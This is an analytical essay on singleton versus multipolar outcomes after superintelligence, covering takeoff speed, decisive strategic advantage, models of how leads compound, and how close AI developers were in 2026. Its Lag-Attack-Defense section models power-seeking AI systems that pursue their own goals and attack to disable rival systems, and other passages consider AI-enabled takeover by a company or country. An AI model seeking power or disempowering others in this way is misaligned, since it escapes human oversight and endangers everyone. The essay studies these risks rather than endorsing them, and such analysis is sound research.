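# Whether a Multipolar Outcome After Machine Intelligence Is Desirable

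## What "singleton" and "multipolar" mean, and what is being asked

In a multipolar outcome, several independent powers remain after superintelligence arrives, and none of them can overrule the rest. The alternative is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" in the early 2000s, and writers on AI have argued ever since about which outcome to expect and which to hope for.

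### Takeoff, lead and decisive advantage

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain that matters. A program that outdid people at research, planning, trade and persuasion together would qualify, but one that only beats everyone at chess does not. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called the takeoff. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished a slow takeoff of decades or centuries, a moderate one of months or years, and a fast one of minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary from an online reading group on the book, he thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

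In a short 2014 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a takeoff of months as fast and one of years as slow. They would therefore call a three-year takeoff "slow", while Bostrom would call it "moderate". They also allow a takeoff to be measured to the point at which AI does almost all economically productive work, which may not coincide with the arrival of superintelligence. It is safest to use "slow" only for takeoffs of many years and "fast" only for those of days or weeks.

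Takeoff speed affects the number of powers because it changes how large a gap in capability the front-runner gets from a given lead in time. A six-month lead may give a laboratory only a modest advantage if takeoff lasts twenty years, but if takeoff lasts a week, the laboratory will have superintelligence before its nearest rival's takeoff begins. The capability gap can even grow while the lead in time shrinks, as it does if the lead falls from six months to two but progress becomes more than three times as fast.

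When that gap is large enough, the front-runner has a decisive strategic advantage: it could dominate the world if it chose to. In the reading-group discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States may have held such an advantage just after the Manhattan Project and declined to use it. Another doubted this, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany and could have survived losing a few cities. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have struggled to. So such an advantage does not by itself create a singleton, and it can be quite unclear who holds it.

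Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it is supposed to serve want. This is separate from how power is distributed. A perfectly aligned system controlled by a dictator makes the dictator stronger, and even a world of a hundred powers may contain a hundred misaligned systems.

### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton by two powers. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and it can effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it.

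A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so strong that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom also counts cases with no ruler at all. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, those cultures together would form an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code could also qualify. Its followers might give one another preferential treatment, so that once enough people follow the code and can check and punish breaches, outsiders do better by joining, and eventually everyone does. If the code prescribes enough to coordinate the whole world's actions, it is a singleton.

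These cases all share the ability to solve coordination problems on a global scale. In a coordination problem, each party acts sensibly for itself but helps bring about a result that all would rather avoid. In an arms race, the standard example, each state arms because the other might, and both end up poorer and no safer.

One reader complained that if shared moral codes can count as a singleton, the definition is so broad that we already live in one. Bostrom's requirement of two powers answers most of this complaint, since several governments could start a nuclear war tomorrow without any higher agency being able to stop them, and nobody can tax the great powers against their will. The complaint has more force against looser definitions, such as the one in Pablo's wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, which requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent and does not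 specify how roughly.

A singleton need not be intrusive. Bostrom allows that it might contain a great variety of groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does, and that a superintelligent one might work almost unnoticed, enforcing a few background conditions such as security. In the discussion under Grace's post, Sebastian Hagen sketched an AI that would let human development run its course and step in only to block existential catastrophes. Many people who dislike the idea of a world government are picturing something much more intrusive. The definition doesn't settle whether anyone could build such a limited singleton and keep it limited.

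"Singleton" is a broader term than "unipolar outcome". In a unipolar outcome, one actor, whether an AI, a company, a state or a small group, overpowers all others. A singleton can arise that way or by agreement.

### Systems, developers and powers

People arguing about "one or many" often conflate the number of AI systems, the number of organisations that develop them, and the number of powers at the top. These numbers can differ enormously.

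If a company runs a million copies of one model, can redirect or shut down any of them, and faces no outsider able to resist it, the outcome is unipolar. This is true even if the copies do different jobs and some haggle with one another on behalf of different customers, so that the economy looks crowded from the inside. The company's control is essential, because if the copies became able to refuse their owner, the top-level power would pass to them. There would then be one such power or many, depending on whether the copies acted together.

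Now suppose two hundred states each have their own laboratories and AI systems, and all are bound by a treaty on weapons and AI. An inspectorate enforces the treaty with overwhelming force, and no member or outsider can break it. This world is a singleton despite its many AI systems and developers, because it has one decision-making agency at the highest level, provided that the treaty covers enough to give that agency real control. Without the inspectorate, the same states with the same AI systems would form a multipolar world.

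The number of powers can also differ from the number of developers in other ways. Five competing AI companies in one country amount to one power if the government can seize their data centres at will. Licensing could instead produce more powers than developers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect that commercial developers would license out copies of their systems, and they give this as a reason to expect many powers. This reason holds only if licensees can keep running their copies against the developer's wishes, because a customer whose supplier can cut off access is not an independent power.

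Published definitions differ in what they count. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an online glossary entry by Raemon and Dakara, defines a scenario as multipolar if no single AI or agent takes over the world. The treaty world is multipolar by that test, since nobody took over, but a singleton by Bostrom's. Read literally, the glossary definition also makes a dead world multipolar. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how AI could shift power between states, avoids this by listing existential catastrophe as a separate outcome, but it describes the unipolar case as one *nation* gaining a decisive advantage and using it, which leaves out companies and AIs. The number of top-level powers is the most relevant count for judging desirability, because it determines whether anybody can overrule everybody else.

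### Two claims and where they come from

Discussions of multipolar outcomes usually involve two claims. The first is a prediction that a slower takeoff makes a multipolar outcome more likely. The second is a judgement about whether such an outcome would be good or bad. Someone who accepts the prediction can judge the outcome either way.

The word "singleton" appears in an appendix to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), a survey of ways in which humanity could be destroyed or permanently held back. The appendix argues that digital minds could multiply very fast, and that those that spent resources on pursuits we value but that yield no competitive advantage would lose ground to those that did not. Only a policy that held everywhere could protect them, and that might require a singleton, meaning a single independent agent at the highest level. But *Existential Risks* also lists a repressive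 world government among the disasters, as well as a small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own peculiar values on everyone. It also contains an early version of the prediction about speed, which is that if an uploaded human mind improved itself suddenly, it could reach superhuman intelligence while everybody else stayed near the human level.

His 2005 note developed these remarks into a defined concept. It listed the advantages of a singleton, chiefly that it avoids ruinous competition, and the disadvantages, chiefly that everything depends on the singleton turning out well. It also proposed the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, which Bostrom considered more likely true than not.

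The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky first examined the prediction at length in late 2008, when they argued about it in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is slang for a very rapid takeoff. Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that plans to improve its tools in secret, use them to make still better ones, and then burst out and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, and whose declared aim was to build tools that help to build tools. The team displaced nobody and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights,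 which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought that the arrival of human brains was a better precedent, and that an AI able to improve itself could make a large jump in one place.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about which outcome would be better, though not in a clear-cut way. Yudkowsky worried that in a world of many powers, entities that can all attack one another would spend vast resources on defence and deterrence, according to a passage quoted in the comments on his post *Singletons Rule OK* (2008). Hanson replied that it was not obvious we would reject a singleton if we could choose the sort we wanted. He was alarmed by the total war that creating one might require. James Miller, an economist who had contributed a guest post, suggested that the two men might be talking about different periods, since many powers could persist for some time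 after the first human-level digital minds and one could still prevail later. A prediction about the number of powers therefore needs a date, and the singleton hypothesis, which says that a singleton will "eventually" form, is compatible with a long multipolar period.

Others assumed that how fast superintelligence arrives is tied to how many actors are involved. A 2013 post on the economics blog Econlib sided with Hanson and expected superintelligence, if it comes at all, to arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner". But these are two separate properties, and the claim that they go together needs an argument.

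Bostrom's 2014 book gave both possibilities a common vocabulary. *Superintelligence 17*, the reading group's summary of the chapter on multipolar scenarios, warns that the small space the book gives these scenarios probably does not reflect a wider consensus, and names Hanson as perhaps the loudest defender of the view that they are more likely. In the same year, Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote that a slow takeoff seemed more likely to end with many powers, since competitors would have time to catch up, but that it was unclear whether this was good overall. They saw some advantages in it, such as keeping something closer to the existing balance of power for a while and making the world depend less on any one AI system behaving well. They also had reasons to favour a slow takeoff that have nothing to do with the number of powers, so a slow takeoff could be desirable even if a multipolar outcome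 is not. Safety researchers would have a period in which they saw the danger more clearly, which could make their work several times more valuable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought it perhaps even more important that concern about AI would spread through society, which could bring in hundreds of times as much work on securing a good outcome.

### Standards for judging an outcome

"Desirable" can mean several things here. The most basic test is whether humanity survives the transition and afterwards. A second is whether people keep their influence, since they could survive in comfort and have no say in anything important. They might lose that say through a seizure of power or through gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. A third test is whether the wealth and security that superintelligence makes possible are distributed fairly, and whether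 people who own no part of it get any.

Another standard is whether mistakes can be corrected. The opposite is lock-in, where a state of affairs becomes practically impossible to change. By this standard, a bad ruler who can lose power is better than a mediocre one who can't. The last standard is long-run value, meaning how much of what is possible and worth having is ever achieved. A calm and prosperous world may still be a disaster by this standard. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth, even if nobody dies.

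How outcomes rank can depend on the standard used to judge them. One participant in the discussion of *Singletons Rule OK* preferred contending powers, even with many incidental casualties, to any singleton he could think of, because he expected a tyrant to eventually capture a singleton and leave no hope of restoring freedom. He put the ability to correct mistakes above the safety of individuals. Carl Shulman, another guest contributor to the 2008 debate, also valued the ability to correct mistakes but reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that if we are unsure what is right, a singleton has the advantage that it can dissolve itself, whereas nobody can recall self-copying colonists once they have set out into space. Shulman also pointed out that competition might fill the universe with more minds, while a singleton might limit their number, so someone who judges by total well-being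 may prefer the competitive world and someone who judges by average well-being may not.

"Singleton" and "multipolar" each cover a range of outcomes, from good to terrible, so comparing the best singleton with the worst multipolar world, or the reverse, doesn't show which arrangement is more desirable. A fair comparison has to weigh the kinds of each that are likely to arise, and it also needs a rule for choosing between them. Bostrom proposed a rule he called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Someone who follows it will prefer a world with modest prospects and little risk of such a disaster to one with splendid prospects and a high risk.

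## Models of how takeoff speed affects the number of powers

Whether a slower takeoff results in more powers, as is predicted, depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with how far apart in time the rival projects are. According to Grace's summary of the fifth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their rivals, which is longer than a fast takeoff would last.

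Bostrom thought that one project could win even when takeoffs overlap. In his example, which the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote in order to dispute, takeoff lasts a year and the second project starts six months after the first. Each project needs nine months to reach the crossover, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The first project finishes in month 12, three months before the second reaches the crossover. So the takeoff can be twice as long as the lead and still produce a single winner, if progress after the crossover is fast enough.

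### From a lead in time to a lead in capability

If capability grows at a steady rate, the front-runner's advantage is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. A three-month lead then gives these ratios:

| Capability doubles every | Front-runner's capability relative to its rival's |
|---|---|
| three years | 1.06 |
| year | 1.2 |
| month | 8 |
| week | about 8,000 |

A project would need a three-year lead to get a ratio of 8 from yearly doubling.

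Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, applies the same reasoning to today's AI companies. The top few have stayed within a few months of one another, a gap that matters little while their products are fairly interchangeable. But if a company is a few months ahead when AI catches up with human AI researchers, Cotra sees a good chance that it would quickly develop systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's. If it kept them to itself, it might develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

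It is much less clear how large a ratio would be decisive. In a guest contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That is about thirteen doublings, so a team with a three-month lead would have to double its capability every week. One reader objected that the team would not need to outproduce everyone, because it could try to defeat only the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others make. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought others would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm steal theirs.

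The billion-dollar budget is out of date. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), frontier AI companies now deploy more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. By Christiano's arithmetic, a project with a budget of $100 billion needs only a 100-fold gain. A three-month lead would be long enough for that gain if capability doubled about every two weeks, which is still extremely fast.

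### What limits the speed

If two projects follow the same path a few months apart, whether the ratio between them changes depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*. This compares the growth of an automated research workforce with the rate at which further discoveries get harder. If *r* is 1, the two balance, so progress continues at the same rate and the ratio stays constant. If *r* is below 1, progress slows and the ratio narrows. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates and the ratio widens.

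*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has a toy model of the accelerating case, in which output at time *t* is e^(t^n) and *n* is greater than 1. If *n* is 2 and the leader is three months ahead, its output is at first 6% larger than the follower's. Four years later, with the same three-month lead, its output is nearly eight times as large.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range once AI did all AI research, and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues judge that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start this acceleration, though newer systems are probably getting close.

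These estimates rest on limited data, and other bottlenecks could well appear. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. If every improvement required a new training run, a project three months ahead would be only one generation ahead, however capable its AI researchers were. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, and more efficient methods could shorten the run, but nobody knows how much either can speed up progress. Experiments also need chips and electricity, and chip factories and power stations take years to build.

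The front-runner would also have to turn its capability into power before its rivals caught up. Winning elections takes years, and cornering the market in chips would probably take longer than a few months. Sabotaging a rival's training run over the network might take only days, but the rival would have AI nearly as good to guard it. Chan and colleagues write that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace. They add that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technological progress much if it has to wait for physical experiments, supply chains and regulators.

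### Kokotajlo's argument about soft takeoff

Christiano has said that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Such a "soft" takeoff is continuous and spreads across many projects, and people often cite it as a reason not to expect a single winner. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture but gave at least a 30% chance that some project would become able to take over the world.

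His argument starts from how quickly military technology has gone out of date since industrialisation. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world. So a thirty-year lead would have been decisive, but no country ever got that far ahead. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required shrinks to between 3 and 0.3 years, and technology projects quite often have leads of that size.

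Kokotajlo used a toy model to answer the objection that one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. In the model, projects discover innovations and either publish or hoard them. Each project can use all the public innovations plus the ones it has hoarded. The project with the biggest hoard therefore discovers slightly more than the next project and adds to its hoard faster. Its advantage over any single rival grows even though the rest of the world combined discovers far more.

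The model assumes that the leader can keep its secrets and doesn't need to sell them. Kokotajlo expected spies and leakers to speed up much less than research would, since they would still be humans in human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also noted that DeepMind had run at a loss for years, which suggested that investors or a government could support a secretive project for long enough.

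In his scenario, a one-year lead narrows to six months midway through takeoff, and he equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. That requires progress at 30 to 300 times the industrial pace. At 10 to 100 times the industrial pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and about half of that range is below the thirty years his argument requires.

Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), written in early 2021, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If everyone innovates ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs less than four months to collect 300. To stay three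 years ahead, the leader would have to hoard 3,000.

Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project hoards all its ideas, the distance between the cars grows but the gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally and providing nine-tenths of the first car's acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

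One commenter asked whether the ability to take over the world should depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo granted that it might. Since the lead in ideas keeps growing, this would preserve some of the original argument, but probably not much. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas are available to everyone, a rival with no secrets of its own still ends up with about nine-tenths as many ideas as the leader. The ratio of the leader's ideas to the rival's therefore never gets much above 1.1 unless the leader began with many secret ideas.

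Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it, and that such leads are common. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. Small groups often gain control of large ones, he pointed out, so a company might capture a government by lobbying and "skullduggery" without fighting it. But he told a commenter who wanted to save the essay that its core argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, since it is harder for any project to stay far ahead when a takeoff is spread across more of them.

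### How much a follower can copy

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, combines acceleration and copying in one model. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader covers this distance in 18 months. The follower's speed is the sum of two terms:

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

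The second term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. In Gan's main scenario, diffusion closes about 11% of the gap each month (δ ≈ 0.11).

The follower starts six months behind, which is less than 6% of the scale. The leader takes 15 months to reach the halfway point and 3 more to cover the rest, so a rival three months behind at the end would still be at the halfway point. Diffusion limits this widening of the gap because it helps the follower more the further it falls behind, but it weakens as the gap closes. At the start, it provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stopped then, the follower would need 12 months to close the six-month gap, or 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates for real countries, but they show that copying can keep a rival in the race without bringing it level quickly.

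Whether rivals can copy the leader depends partly on how developers make money. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts takeoff scenarios by their assumptions, compares developers who sell each advance as soon as it is marketable with developers who keep advances for their own use. If developers sell, anyone with capital can buy what the leader has, which favours many powers. If they don't, the leading project may at some point stop trying to earn money and use all its AI to improve itself. Renting out the AI would be much like selling it, because a rich rival could hire the best available intelligence to build its own. Cotra would legally require companies to sell access to any model they use internally.

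Rivals may also keep up by stealing a developer's models. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), current cybersecurity cannot stop well-resourced states from doing this, and competitors who can are unlikely to fall far behind, provided they have the skill to use and improve the stolen models. It adds that very advanced AI might be decisive against rivals with today's AI, but not against rivals only slightly behind.

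### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find, more surprisingly, that takeoff time doesn't matter at all. They model AI systems that act strategically and seek power for themselves. The first system to arrive tries to disable its potential rivals, and the second tries to protect itself in time. An attack permanently disempowers its target unless the target has already completed a defence, which always holds.

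"Takeoff" here means the period from when such a system comes into existence until it is pursuing its own goals freely and can plan an attack or a defence. Takeoff may end before the system is superintelligent.

Suppose the first system begins its takeoff at time zero. It can attack once takeoff time plus attack time has passed. The second system begins later, by a period called the lag, and needs its own takeoff time and then its defence time. So the first system wins if:

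takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Both systems take equally long over takeoff, so it cancels:

attack < lag + defence

Even if the defender can build a defence as quickly as its rival can prepare an attack, it loses, because the lag makes it start later.

This inequality implies that the first system wins if either the defence time or the lag alone is longer than the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate this with someone who expects a lag of months, an attack time of days and a defence time about half as long. The probabilities they give this person imply at least a 92% chance of a single winner.

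They also show how to use estimates of each duration to calculate the chance that the first system wins. Suppose the lag, attack time and defence time are normally distributed, with averages of 15, 30 and 3 and standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. Lag plus defence time minus attack time then averages −12, with a standard deviation of the square root of 9 + 9 + 1, or about 4.4. The first system wins only if this total is above zero, which is 2.75 standard deviations above the average, so its chance is about 0.003. A lag of 60 with an attack time of 6 makes a single winner almost certain. The answer is quite sensitive to the lag. In the first case, raising the average lag from 15 to 27 would make the odds even.

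It's hard to say which durations are realistic. Based on cybersecurity research, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards the view that attack is faster than defence. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. But a defender with enough resources can find and fix nearly all the flaws, so the advantage may shift to defence as spending rises.

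### Adding choice, uncertainty and more rivals

In the simple model the first system always attacks. A more realistic one would attack only if it expected to gain by it. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's extended model, a system that believes it has a probability *p* of winning attacks if:

*p* × value of victory + (1 − *p*) × value of a failed attack > value of not attacking

Suppose victory is worth 100, peace 20 and a failed attack 10. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 11%. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −100, the chance must exceed 60%. This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that attacks will almost always occur unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Potential victims should nearly always build defences, because being disabled is much worse than wasting some effort.

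Little changes if the second system can also attack, because its attack succeeds only if its lag plus its attack time is shorter than the first system's defence time, and it risks being disabled while it prepares. Uncertainty about who is ahead has a larger effect. A system that might be either six months ahead or six months behind has more reason to choose defence, because it has less reason to expect its own attack to succeed and more reason to fear that another system is already preparing one.

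More rivals also favour defence, since the attacker has to divide its resources and defeat every one of them. With a 90% chance of beating each of ten rivals, it would have only a 35% chance of beating them all if the contests were independent. The contests would probably not be independent, because a technique that breaks one rival's defences may well break the others'. Extra rivals with similar systems could therefore offer less protection than this calculation implies.

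The model leaves out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that the systems could trust each other to keep a deal, but they accept that large gains from trade might persuade the leader to keep one, which would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

### Whether takeoff time really cancels

The cancellation depends on both systems' takeoffs being equally long. If the second system can copy the first, its takeoff may well be shorter. Suppose the second system starts six months later, attack takes three months and defence one, and copying shortens the second takeoff by a fifth. If the first takeoff lasts three months, copying saves less than three weeks, and the second system completes its defence 6.4 months after the first takeoff ends, long after the attack. If the first takeoff lasts two years, copying saves almost five months, and the defence is ready after 2.2 months, before the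 attack. The slower takeoff therefore produces two powers instead of one, even though the initial lag, attack time and defence time are the same. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that the model can easily accommodate different takeoff times, but they keep them equal for simplicity.

Attack and defence times could also depend on takeoff speed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that both would be shorter if the first systems were already very advanced when they became able to act. A slow takeoff gives software companies and governments years to use AI that is not yet dangerous to find and repair weaknesses, so part of the defence may be in place before anyone can attack. It also gives the leader time to prepare. Which effect is larger depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack compared with those needed to defend.

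The model's most important assumption is that timing alone determines whether an attack succeeds. Economists who study conflict more often make the chance of victory depend on the two sides' relative strength. In the simplest version, a side that is *k* times as strong wins with probability *k*/(*k* + 1). A three-month lead then gives a 54% chance of victory if capability doubles yearly and 89% if it doubles monthly. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that the shape of takeoff does affect the outcome once success is a matter of probability. This assumption seems more realistic, since a defence built by a much weaker system would hardly be certain to hold. The model is still useful for showing that takeoff speed matters only through the lag, the time needed to attack or defend, and the relative strength of the two sides.

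### Whether one country could outgrow the world

A slow takeoff could also end with a single power without any attack. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the country that leads in AI could grow until other countries were economically irrelevant.

When two countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes never change. But if AI and robots can do all work, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, and growth may speed up. Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts twice as large as another. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, it is eleven times the size of the smaller, which hasn't doubled. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate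 growth significantly, and without acceleration the larger country wouldn't pull ahead in this way.

Trade also affects whether one country can pull ahead. If the United States has a quarter of world output and everyone else trades together, the larger bloc pulls ahead. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave the others behind. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

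No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be painful. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover the Dutch company ASML's know-how before it could make advanced chips alone. Forethought argues that a leading country might cut off trade anyway. If output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, the leader would still produce more than half of the total, and it would recover quickly because its economy would soon double every year or faster. It could also use the threat of cutting off trade to negotiate terms that kept it ahead.

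Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. Followers can adopt technologies that the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. There is also strong reason to expect the leader to help them, because American AI would be most valuable in combination with factories, materials and workers, most of which are in other countries. American companies would compete to advise German manufacturers on building robots, and those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales its own companies badly wanted to make. Forethought thinks only a concerted effort would succeed, perhaps by an allied bloc shutting out authoritarian states, or by a small group that had taken over the government.

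A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that copying would help followers much less than this, because once AIs do the research, no human employees would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. A leader further into its intelligence explosion would also be harder to hack. The commenter thought even a small country could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, as long as the others didn't attack it or impose a severe trade embargo. These obstacles to spying and hacking would make the leader's research harder to steal, but they don't answer the point about factories, since a robot sold abroad can be taken apart.

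Countries falling behind the leader might well attack it or impose an embargo. Forethought sets military intervention aside, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that if the United States were clearly pulling ahead, China might have reason to stop it by force while it still could. Countries that are each weaker than the leader may be stronger together, and a slow divergence gives them time to notice and form an alliance.

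A lead in growth might also be temporary, because the others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Forethought answers that the leader could claim resources in space before then. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country with 90% of world output could make its dominance permanent by taking 90% of the solar system's resources. It is less clear whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly everything.

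Forethought thinks it unlikely, though plausible, that a single company could do the same. The company would first have to gain a monopoly on frontier AI, then acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world before losing that monopoly. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months would have to double its capital every month to reach $512 trillion. Forethought estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after human-level AI, but later added that much faster doubling was more plausible if a burst of software progress came first.

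### When a slower takeoff leaves more powers

A slower takeoff makes a multipolar outcome more likely if the time gap between projects doesn't grow along with the takeoff. Whether it grows depends on why the takeoff is slow. If each improvement requires an enormously expensive data centre, few rivals may be able to follow, and a lead of months could become a lead of years. If takeoff is slow because the leader is holding back, rivals will draw closer, as they do in Gan's model when the leader stops.

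Rivals must also be able to buy, steal or rediscover what the leader knows, and use the extra time to build defences that hold against a somewhat stronger opponent. If the leader can keep most of its advances to itself while growth accelerates, a takeoff of several years could still produce one dominant power.

The prediction is much stronger for the first years after superintelligence than for the long run. Many powers could survive takeoff but later lose out to a country or bloc with more than half of world output. Avoiding that would require technology to keep spreading, growth to level off before the gap became overwhelming, or the weaker powers to unite in time.

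## How close the leading AI developers are in 2026

No AI company had a long lead over its closest rivals in 2026. The models released by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another in capability, and the best Chinese models were usually four to eight months behind. It is harder to tell how far apart the companies' unreleased models are, and whether AI that helps with AI research will soon widen small leads.

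### Gaps between the top companies

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024 the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, as Epoch AI calculates, so a gap in points translates roughly into months. Epoch AI listed these scores in May 2026:

| Developer | Best listed model | Score | Months behind, at 14 points a year |
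|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 | 3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155 | 4 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 152 | 7 |

The order of the first four is unreliable. GPT-5.5 Pro's true score could be anywhere from 156 to 167, and Muse Spark's from 151 to 164.

The developers' order also changes often and depends on which abilities are compared. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, above all coding agents. OpenAI still topped Epoch's list that spring. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second.

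Some individual tests show much larger gaps. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In results Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 21%. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about 21%, so the gap between two Anthropic models was about as large as the gap between the companies. The best agent had scored 2.5% in October 2025. When scores rise that fast, a model released a few months later can easily double its predecessor's result, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days after Anthropic made this comparison.

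### Restricted and unreleased models

Rankings of released models leave out the models that developers withhold. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's own graph that the model scored about 161 on the capabilities index, against 153 for the company's best model two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's scores don't match Epoch's exactly, but including Mythos Preview in the table above would probably have put Anthropic first.

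OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Mythos Preview. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, found that both models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, includes scores for both. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 41%. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 led 71% to 66%. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use with added safeguards. The restriction therefore lasted about two months, during which at least one rival was close behind and on some tasks ahead.

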